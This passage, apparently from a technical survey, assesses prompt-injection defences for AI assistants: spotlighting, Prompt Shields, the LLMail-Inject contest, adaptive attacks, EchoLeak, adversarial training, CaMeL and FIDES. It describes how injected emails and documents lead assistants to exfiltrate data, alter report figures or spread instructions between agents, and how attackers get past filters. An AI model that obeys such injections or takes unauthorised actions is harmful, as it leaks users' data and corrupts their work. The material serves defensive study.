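Microsoft's best-known defence inside the prompt is called spotlighting. The application alters outside text so that it looks different from the user's request, and the system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three versions:

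- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the outside text.
- Datamarking puts a mark between all the words, so that a line in a supplier's price list becomes "Oak^desk^240^euros".
- Encoding rewrites the text in a standard code that a capable model can read. In ROT13, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, "desk" becomes "qrfx".

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents containing injections and gave them to OpenAI's GPT models. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without any defence, between 50% and 60% of the injections worked. A plain warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not harm the model's performance on four standard language tests, but encoding did because GPT-3.5-Turbo made mistakes when decoding. The researchers therefore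 recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

Those models are long out of date, and the attacks were easy ones. Every injection was a variation on an instruction to reply with a single keyword and nothing else.

Spotlighting's marks are meant to show the model where each word came from, but they may work for a different reason. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version on Google's own model and found that the marks worked mainly by breaking the attack's words into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to respond to them. A defence that works this way gives little assurance against wording it has not been tested on.

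### Filters in front of the model

Prompt Shields is Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections. Microsoft trained it on known attacks in several languages and keeps updating it. It checks outside text before the text can influence the model's answer, but it only reports whether it detected an attack. The application has to block the text or take some other action.

In July 2026 Microsoft added a prompt injection filter to Defender for Office 365, its email security service. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the filter scans messages before they reach a mailbox and quarantines any that contain an injection as high-confidence phishing. Customers with the more expensive Plan 2 licence get it by default. It began as a public preview, with general release planned for early September.

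Blocking the email before delivery prevents Copilot from acting on it, but the filter has gaps. Copilot can also read shared mailboxes that the user has access to, so Office 365 for IT Pros advises companies to license any shared mailbox that receives outside mail. The filter does not apply to messages that have already arrived, whereas the separate policy that stops Copilot from using external email does. The filter also checks only email, so it could miss both documents in Måløy's example, where the employee downloads the market analysis from a website and her colleague could open her report from shared storage.

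### LLMail-Inject

The best public measurements of Prompt Shields come from a contest that Microsoft helped to run. In the contest, 839 people made 461,640 attempts to take control of a simulated email assistant (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*).

Each contestant wrote an email to the assistant's simulated user, who then made a fixed request, such as asking for a summary of recent messages. The attempt succeeded if the email got into the assistant's context, escaped detection and made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. On one level, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email. Contestants knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked, and after each attempt they learned which stages they had passed.

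Besides spotlighting and Prompt Shields, the organisers used TaskTracker, which looks for a change in a model's internal state after it reads outside text, and an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to decide whether an email contains an injection. Some levels combined all four defences.

In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, about 3,000 of 370,724 attempts succeeded, or less than 1%. The defences look weaker when success is counted by team instead of by attempt. The second column below covers the profit-forecast level with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The third averages over all levels and counts only teams that eventually succeeded. The last shows how many attacks each detector caught, out of the first-phase attacks that made the assistant try to send an email.

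| Defence | Teams that beat it | Average attempts before first success | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All combined | 17% | – | – |

The LLM judge caught 99.4% of the attacks, yet nearly a third of the teams that tried to get past it succeeded. The 99.4% includes attacks that contestants had aimed at other defences. A team facing the judge could target its particular weaknesses, and had hundreds of tries to find one.

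Prompt Shields did worst. An updated version caught 68% of the first-phase attacks but only 49% of those from a second phase, when contestants were writing against stronger defences. The researchers had set it to raise no false alarms on their sample of harmless emails. A more sensitive setting would have caught more attacks but also flagged more ordinary mail, since office email is full of instructions that are usually legitimate, such as "Please send the figures to Omar by Friday." Microsoft has had more than a year to improve the classifier, so these figures may not describe the current version.

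In the first phase, emails that evaded detection were less likely to work on the assistant. About 19% of the emails that a defence detected made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. This favours the defenders, because a second layer would be less useful if injections that read like normal business text tended to fool both the detector and the assistant. Some of the undetected emails were probably feeble attempts with little in them to detect, but the gap also suggests that contestants often had to weaken an attack to hide it.

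For the second phase, in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened every defence and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. Contestants made 90,916 more attempts, and none beat the full combination of defences when it protected GPT-4o-mini. This is the best evidence for layered probabilistic controls, but it does not show which layer mattered, because the organisers changed so many at once.

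### When the attacker moves second

Researchers have tested most published defences by running a fixed list of old attacks and counting how many work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests are close to worthless for security. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, using methods that learned from failed attempts. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

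A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks got past three of four commercial or open-source filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. The team also held a contest in which over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting alone.

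These percentages measure how often a determined search eventually found a working attack, so they aren't comparable with the "less than 1%" from LLMail-Inject, which measures how often a single attempt worked. The automated search could also see how confident a filter was in each verdict, which a customer of a commercial assistant normally can't, and the researchers deliberately put no tight limit on computing power. But the human contestants did better with less information, and taken together they succeeded every time in the scenarios where the team compared the two, while the search succeeded 69% of the time.

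Nasr and colleagues also say that stacking more filters does not solve the problem, which seems to conflict with the unbeaten combination of defences in LLMail-Inject. The contests differed in too many ways to resolve this. Contestants in the second phase of LLMail-Inject had five weeks and never saw a confidence score, and the combination included an LLM judge and TaskTracker, which are harder to fool than the small text classifiers Nasr and colleagues tested. A team with more time might have beaten it. As Nasr and colleagues point out, a test can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove that it is secure. They still recommend filters as a limited part of a larger defence, because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

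### EchoLeak

Layers of defence had already failed together in a commercial product. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that one email from outside a company could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send confidential internal data to the attacker. The attack worked if the victim later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for an answer, even if she had not opened the email or clicked anything. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

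*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that got past three safeguards: Microsoft's injection classifier, which should have caught the email; a filter on Copilot's answers, which should have removed the means of sending data out; and a browser rule, which should have blocked contact with unapproved sites. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on June 11, and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

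Only the first of those safeguards was probabilistic. The answer filter and the browser rule were ordinary code that gave the same result every time, but, like Semantic Kernel's list of forbidden operations, they didn't cover every case.

EchoLeak also shows why multiplying failure rates is misleading. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, one attack in a thousand should get through all three. That calculation works for accidents, but a researcher can work on the safeguards one at a time, keeping whatever gets past the first while studying the second, and end up with a single attack that passes all three whenever anyone uses it.

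Reddy and Gujral suggest several measures to prevent a repeat, including wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model to treat it as having no authority. This technique is a form of delimiting, the weakest of the three versions of spotlighting in Microsoft's own tests. They also write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. That is a much firmer defence, but it makes the assistant less useful.

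### Training the model to resist

The main reason for optimism is that the models themselves are getting better at resisting injected instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from LLMail-Inject on models that had not been part of the contest. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks in the same styles, of which 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. Nobody refined the new attacks after a failure, so these figures are a lower bound on what a patient attacker could achieve. Still, the improvement is clear, and it holds for attacks written by people as well as for the artificial ones in older benchmarks.

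Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded less than 5% of the time on existing benchmarks, but 32% of the replayed attacks worked. Nasr and colleagues attribute failures like this to training on a fixed collection of attacks. They note that in earlier research on image recognition, the training that produced real robustness used attacks that improved along with the model.

OpenAI has since adopted that approach. Its *GPT-Red* (July 2026) introduced a model that attacks the company's other models. The attacker and the defending models train against each other, so each improvement on one side makes the other's task harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. On a benchmark of direct injections, that model failed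 one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier, according to The Hacker News (2026). IT Brief Australia reports that it also resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct injections across a broad set of tests.

Those are large improvements, but in direct injection. On July 15, the day OpenAI published them, Måløy reproduced the indirect Word attack on GPT-5.6.

Figures for indirect injection came with the next generation of models. In October 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and the related GPT-6 Luna 95.80%. On a test of whether the model keeps to its system prompt when other text conflicts with it, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99%. Cross takes the indirect figures from an analysis of OpenAI's system card by the blog CellCog. How much they mean depends heavily on the test conditions, above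 all how many tries each attack had and whether it adapted to the model. A score of 97.13% would be a considerable achievement against an attacker as persistent as GPT-Red, but if the attacks were fixed, it is the kind of score that dropped sharply under adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

Even on the favourable reading, about one injection in 35 worked on GPT-6 Sol. The gap between the two kinds of test makes sense because outside text is often supposed to influence the answer. A model can learn to refuse attempts to overrule its system prompt much more easily than it can learn which sentences in a report template to follow.

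### What a one per cent failure rate is worth

Against a filter that stops 99% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes a hundred has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. At GPT-6 Sol's reported failure rate of 2.87%, it would pass 50% at the 24th attempt, and at a rate of 0.05%, only after nearly 1,400. For small failure rates, cutting the rate to a sixth means an attacker needs about six times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

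Treating attempts as independent understates the risk if attackers learn from their failures. If an attacker's first ten attempts each have a 1% chance of success, and that chance doubles after every ten failures, he has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. If the chance stayed at 1%, the figure would be 39%. The doubling is hypothetical, but the contest results also don't fit a constant chance of success. If every attempt against Prompt Shields had had the same chance, the number of attempts before a team's first success would have had a standard deviation close to its average of 89, but the standard deviation was 426. Some teams got through almost at once and others needed thousands of tries, as one would expect if success depends on finding the right idea.

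An attacker who only resends exact copies of an attack gains almost nothing from repetition, so their chance of success stays near 1%. Someone who copies a known attack from the internet is in this position, as is anyone who gets only one try at a company before its security staff notice. Filters and trained models stop many of these attackers, and a failed attempt leaves evidence that can warn defenders about the next one. Contestants averaged 506 attempts against the LLM judge and 89 against Prompt Shields, so if they had to test against a company's own systems, the LLM judge would give the company far more opportunities to notice them.

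Even an imperfect filter could make self-copying instructions die out instead of spreading. Suppose ten later documents draw on each document containing the instructions, and Copilot copies the instructions into four of them. If a filter stopped 90% of those copies at random, each carrier would produce 0.4 new carriers on average instead of four, and the chain would soon die out.

A filter's misses are correlated because the copies contain the same or nearly the same text. If it missed the market analysis, it will probably miss the employee's report and her colleague's too. The filter may therefore stop the chain at the first document or not at all. Once someone finds and reports a copy, the similarity helps the defenders. A blocklist like the one in the second phase of LLMail-Inject, which also recognised paraphrases, could stop Copilot from reading every close copy, including those nobody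 had found yet. It would not restore any figures that Copilot had already halved.

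## CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), limits the harm a model can do if it follows injected instructions. Filters and training are meant to keep the model from following them, but CaMeL's design assumes that some injections will succeed. The model that chooses the assistant's actions never reads untrusted text, and ordinary code checks each action before it happens. In tests on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, almost no attacks got past CaMeL, but it failed many harmless tasks. CaMeL protects an assistant's actions much better than the text the assistant writes.

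### Sending Bob a document

CaMeL builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023. The pattern splits an assistant into two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, such as email or file search. A reading model handles untrusted text and has no tools. The planning model refers to the reading model's answers by name, as in "show summary 1 to the user", and never sees what they contain.

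Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the example with which DeepMind exposed a flaw in his pattern. A user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. She adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. In CaMeL, the planning model turns her request into a program in a restricted form of the language Python. Simplified, the program might look like this:

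```
notes   = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address = ask_reading_model("Bob's email address", notes)
title   = ask_reading_model("document Bob asked for", notes)
file    = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The planning model writes all five lines before any part of the system opens the notes. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs them:

1. It fetches the notes and attaches tags, which CaMeL's developers call capabilities. The tags record where the notes came from and who may read them.
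2. It gives the notes to the reading model and asks for Bob's address. The answer must have the form of an email address. Because it came from the notes, the interpreter gives it the same tags.
3. It gets the document's name in the same way, then fetches the file and tags that too.
4. Before sending the email, it runs a policy, a short function that receives the action, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the action. This policy might allow the email only if the recipient is on a list of trusted addresses. For any other address, the interpreter asks the user.

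Suppose someone has planted text in the notes that makes the reading model return a stranger's address. Under the Dual LLM pattern alone, the file would go to the stranger, because the planning model passes the address on without seeing it. In CaMeL, the interpreter stops and requests confirmation, because the address comes from an untrusted source and isn't on the list. It would also stop for Bob's real address if Bob weren't on the list, since the policy doesn't judge whether an address looks suspicious.

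Willison quotes the CaMeL developers' admission that they have not fully solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who get too many approval questions may start approving everything.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, determine every action in the program. Untrusted text can influence which branch the interpreter takes, but it can't add a branch. If the program emails Bob when the notes mention a deadline and otherwise does nothing, planted text could trigger the email to Bob but not an email to a newspaper. The policies separately protect data, for example by keeping a private file from anyone without permission to read it.

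The guarantee takes the user's request on trust, so it wouldn't stop the promotional "Summarize with AI" links.

The guarantee also depends on correct tags. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* repeats a criticism from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of such designs, that CaMeL's interpreter can miss the influence data has by deciding which branch of a program runs. Suppose a program sets a variable to "approved" and changes it to "refused" only if the untrusted notes mention an objection. If they don't, the line that makes the change never runs, and the variable keeps its trusted tag even though the notes decided its value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a case in which an injected answer uses a branch to reveal whether a private value is 0 or 1. Programmers could correct this kind of fault once, in the interpreter, for every program it runs.

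CaMeL also checks each action against its policies separately, just before the action runs. Suppose a company requires approval before its security assistant disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds software that checks the possible paths through the program before it starts. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of the path and tries to write a program that follows the rule.

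### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) combines 97 realistic tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts with attacks to make 629 security tests (949 in a later version). In one test, the user wants a summary of her unread emails and the attacker wants her calendar. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the injected text is placed where an outsider's words would normally appear, such as in an email or a file. Ordinary code then checks what the assistant did, for example whether it sent an email or transferred money.

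*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares defences for an assistant running on GPT-4o. Without a defence, the assistant completed 83.0% of harmless tasks, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the assistant completed only 53.6% of harmless tasks. When attacks were present, it completed slightly more of users' tasks with CaMeL (54.5%) than without it (50.0%). The CaMeL figures come from its developers, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task.

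Three later tests found a larger penalty for using CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), *Kairos* (2026) and *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) each compared CaMeL with a new system of their own.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's published figures, GPT-4o | 57.7% | 0% | 83.0% | 53.6% |
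| *SecureClaw* | – | 0% | – | 29.9% |
| *Kairos*, policies on | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Slack tasks only, policies on | – | 0% | – | 4–6 of 21 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Slack tasks only, policies off | – | 0% | – | 13–17 of 21 |

Researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's system, so these tests may understate what CaMeL can do. Still, in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, which used four 2026 models, CaMeL completed about three times as many tasks with the policies off as with them on. This suggests that the policies caused most of the failures, rather than the separation of planning from reading. Slack is an unfavourable case, however. In the *Kairos* test, CaMeL completed 20.0% of Slack tasks under attack but 49.2% of office tasks.

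Planning without seeing the data causes other failures. The planning model needs the format of each tool's output in advance, and it can't add a step when a result is unexpected. If a user asks her assistant to carry out whatever the minutes assign to her, the planning model can't plan the work, because the list of actions is in the untrusted text. Better models reduce the loss in task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with no policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. They found that it reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

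AgentDojo's attacks are weak, so the perfect security scores are limited evidence of security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a simple filter, a model that removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs. It also reduced successful attacks to zero, and the assistant completed 74.1% of harmless tasks. GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, though they warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed.

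All three got a perfect score on the benchmark, so it can't show which is safest. The best argument for CaMeL is its structure. A cleverer injection might work against the filter or GPT-5.5, but it still couldn't add a line to a program the planning model had already written.

### Several agents, screens and browsers

CaMeL's guarantee covers one assistant, and it can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies switched off: a coordinator that took the user's request, an agent that searched a database and an agent that sent messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. An injection in the database left the first two agents' programs unchanged, but the coordinator put the summary, including the injected text, into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging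 agent's planning model treated those instructions as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instructions. Averaged over five models, attacks on the adapted AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent passed data from one agent to another as instructions.

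Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for whatever might appear on screen. These programs contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for AgentDojo, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

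An attacker could still steer such an agent down a harmful branch. In one test, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice, and the reading model directed the agent to click on it. The program already included closing cookie notices, so the attacker hadn't added an action. A policy would have had difficulty stopping the click, because the coordinates of a click don't show what is on the screen there.

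Google has used part of this idea in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the User Alignment Critic, a model that approves or rejects each action the browser's agent proposes. The critic receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content, so a page can't inject instructions into it directly. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the agent's planning model still reads web pages, which Parker says makes it inherently vulnerable. The critic is also a probabilistic control, because a model judges whether the action serves the user's goal.

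*inside the lethal trifecta blast radius reduction in ai agent deployments*, an undated post from the security company Sophos, states that no production-grade version of CaMeL exists. Ilia Shumailov, a CaMeL co-author, has left Google DeepMind and runs a company that builds tools to secure agents, according to the announcement of his Cambridge talk, *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?* (Shumailov, 2025).

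### A sound plan and a corrupted report

In the example of Bob's document, the danger was an email to the wrong person, and a policy could check the address. A policy has much less to check when the danger is in the text itself. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which shares three authors with the CaMeL paper, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that emails the day's calendar to the user's boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a second email, but it can change the body in any way. They also warn that a drafted reply could carry further injections to the user's coworkers.

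*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes the same limit in formal terms. When the plan is fixed, an injection can only make the reading model's answer wrong, but the program still uses that answer. If the employee in Måløy's example had a CaMeL assistant, its program would fetch her source files, ask the reading model to write the report and save the result. The hidden instructions in the market analysis couldn't make the assistant email out her company's accounts. The reading model could still halve the revenue figures and copy the instructions into the report, and the program would save that report as she had asked.

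The report's tags would correctly list the market analysis as a source. An accurate report from the same files would have identical tags, so a policy that blocked saving the corrupted version would also block the accurate one.

CaMeL wouldn't necessarily stop the spread either. If a colleague used the report as a source, his assistant's planning model wouldn't read it, so the plan would be safe. But the reading model would, and it could copy the hidden instructions into his report too. The instructions could spread through a whole company this way without changing any assistant's plan.

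Giving the reading model smaller tasks would limit the damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest processing each file separately and accepting only answers in a fixed form. In their example, a model checks one file at a time and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can affect only the answer about itself. The employee's assistant could similarly extract a growth rate from the market analysis and revenue from the company's own figures, accepting only a number each time. The market analysis could still supply a false growth rate, but it couldn't change the revenue, and a number can't contain hidden instructions. A model could then write a paragraph from the two numbers without reading either file. But if the employee wants the report to explain the market analysis's reasoning, the model writing it needs text from the analysis, which could contain hidden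 instructions.

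## FIDES: trust labels that follow data through an assistant

CaMeL's planning model has to finish its plan before the assistant opens any files, so it works poorly on tasks where the next step depends on a file's contents. Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) lets the planning model keep making decisions as results come in. Ordinary code labels everything the assistant handles and blocks an action if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that these checks stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, though the assistant completed fewer tasks. By late 2026, FIDES was an experimental option in some of Microsoft's developer tools.

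The idea comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that goes back to Dorothy Denning's work in 1976. File permissions control who can open a payroll file, but not what a program does with the salaries afterwards. Information-flow control attaches a label to the salaries, and the label carries over to anything the program computes from them. Later researchers used the idea to track private data through Android apps.

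### Two labels and a rule for combining them

In FIDES, an integrity label records whether data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label records who may read it, as "public", "secret" or a list of people.

The labels have an order, T ⊑ U, which means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. If the assistant produces $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then $z$ gets the join of their labels, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both:

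$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

A summary of a hundred trusted pages and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted.

For lists of readers, the join keeps only the people who appear on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. A reply based on both emails gets the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. In this case the rule prevents an ordinary mistake that involves no attacker.

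Code can't determine which parts of a language model's input affected its output, so FIDES treats the output as if all of them did. The context therefore has its own label, which is the join of the labels on everything in it. It starts as trusted because FIDES labels the system prompt and the user's request as trusted. Once the planning model reads an outsider's email, the context becomes untrusted, and so does every action the model proposes from then on.

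Before each action, the software compares the labels with a policy for that tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two basic policies. "Trusted action" permits a call only if the model decided on it in a trusted context. "Permitted flow" lets a tool send data only to people who are already allowed to read it. A call to a tool that sends messages needs to meet only one of these policies. If a call fails the check, the software either blocks it or asks the user to approve it. Rewording an injection doesn't change the result, because the check depends on the labels rather than the text.

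In a walkthrough, Microsoft describes an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. A malicious report contains instructions to open a file of passwords and publish the contents as a comment, and the agent tries to follow them. FIDES lets the agent open the file, but then marks the context as private and blocks the public comment, so the passwords don't leak even though the injection fooled the model.

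Some information can still leak indirectly, because someone who sees which tools an agent uses may be able to guess what it has read. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

### Hidden variables and constrained queries

With these rules alone, reading one outside email would block most of the useful tools for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. If a tool returns something that would make the context's label stricter, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still use a tool to send the contents of variable 1 to a colleague without seeing those contents.

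As in CaMeL, a separate reading model with no tools can process the hidden text, and its answer goes into another untrusted variable. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planning model can also read a variable itself, but doing so makes its context untrusted.

A constrained query reduces that drawback. The planning model sends the reading model a question and specifies the form of the answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. The software allows no other output and adds the form to the answer's label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no while still rejecting untrusted free text. An injection can still change the answer from no to yes, but it can't insert an instruction into it.

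Costa and colleagues say this limits the influence of untrusted data to one bit, which is true of a single answer. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases, but the join of their labels is still a yes-or-no label. This is probably a small risk, since the trusted planning model chooses the questions, but a cautious developer might want to limit how many it asks.

### A meeting request, step by step

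In one example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to read her three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

| Step | Label of the new data | Where the data goes | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes her request | T | Context | T |
| A tool fetches the emails | U, free text | Variable 1 | T |
| The reading model checks variable 1 for a meeting request | U, yes/no | Variable 2 | T |
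| The planning model opens variable 2 and finds "yes" | U, yes/no | Context | U, yes/no |
| The reading model extracts the date, time and participants from variable 1 | U, event details | Variable 3 | U, yes/no |
| The planning model asks the calendar tool to create an event from variable 3 | – | Policy check | U, yes/no |

A policy that requires a trusted context would block the last step, because the untrusted "yes" is now in the context. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy that allows a yes or no, since that alone is unlikely to carry an attack. If the planning model had read the emails directly, the context would contain untrusted free text, and even the looser policy would block the event.

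Even when the system works as intended, the event details come from the emails, so planted text could set the wrong time or add a stranger to the participants. A stricter policy could require trusted event details as well, but then the assistant could never create an event from an outsider's email without asking the user.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, with attackers who knew which tools the agent had. On GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Against the best probabilistic defence in the comparison, in which the model selects the tools it is likely to need before starting the task and discards the rest, 20 succeeded. No attack succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on, but 21 did with them off, because the planning model could still open hidden text and follow the instructions in it.

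A simpler agent with labels and policy checks but no hidden variables also stopped every attack. The checks therefore provide the security, and the variables help the agent complete more tasks within those checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, with a simple average of the four categories.

| Agent | Model | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
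| Unprotected | GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Labels and checks only | GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with checks | GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Unprotected | o1 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| Labels and checks only | o1 | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES with checks | o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

With its policy checks on, FIDES with o1 had a task completion rate about 23 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. Costa and colleagues describe the loss as modest and report that FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks, but that figure is for FIDES with the checks off. Some of the loss is deliberate. Many of the banking tasks, for example, tell the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a system that checks only labels can't distinguish from an injection.

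Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that this comparison is unfair. Agents without labels often ask for permission before doing anything consequential, so the researchers counted the approvals each agent needed. With o3-mini, an agent that always asked needed an average of 48.2 approvals to get through the tasks it completed. Adding labels cut this to 32.4, and FIDES cut it to 18.8, with about the same share of tasks completed. When nobody was available to give approval, the three agents completed 24.3%, 35.5% and 50.1% of tasks, respectively. This is a good argument for FIDES where the realistic alternative is an agent that keeps interrupting its user.

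The perfect security score needs qualifying because AgentDojo comes without labels, and Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This meant that no attack could arrive through a mislabeled field, a guarantee that developers of real systems don't have.

The researchers also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successes, including three against FIDES with its checks on. Across all the agents they tested, some of the excluded attacks were calls that the software had blocked, and others were actions the policies allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants. A third group only changed the assistant's text, for example by making it recommend a place to visit. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES does not protect against this last kind. It does label the text as untrusted, so an application could warn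 the user or hide the text.

The Word attack also works by changing text. Like CaMeL, FIDES couldn't distinguish the corrupted report from an accurate one, because it would label both as untrusted.

FIDES also does not catch the model's own mistakes. In one banking task, the assistant was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It decided that a payment was suspicious because of its size, and changed the password without opening the payment's description. The amount had a trusted label, so no policy blocked the change.

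### Who assigns the first labels

The join rule passes on existing labels, but the developer who connects a tool to the agent usually has to decide how to label the tool's data when it first arrives. For an email, the software can treat the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, although one of them may have shared it more widely.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, offers a service that gives agents access to software projects. According to Microsoft, the service can label files from public projects as untrusted and files from private projects as trusted. This rule is easy to apply, but it labels everything a colleague adds to a private project as trusted, including text copied from elsewhere. If a company used the same rule for office documents, the employee's financial report would count as trusted, including the hidden instructions that Copilot had copied into it.

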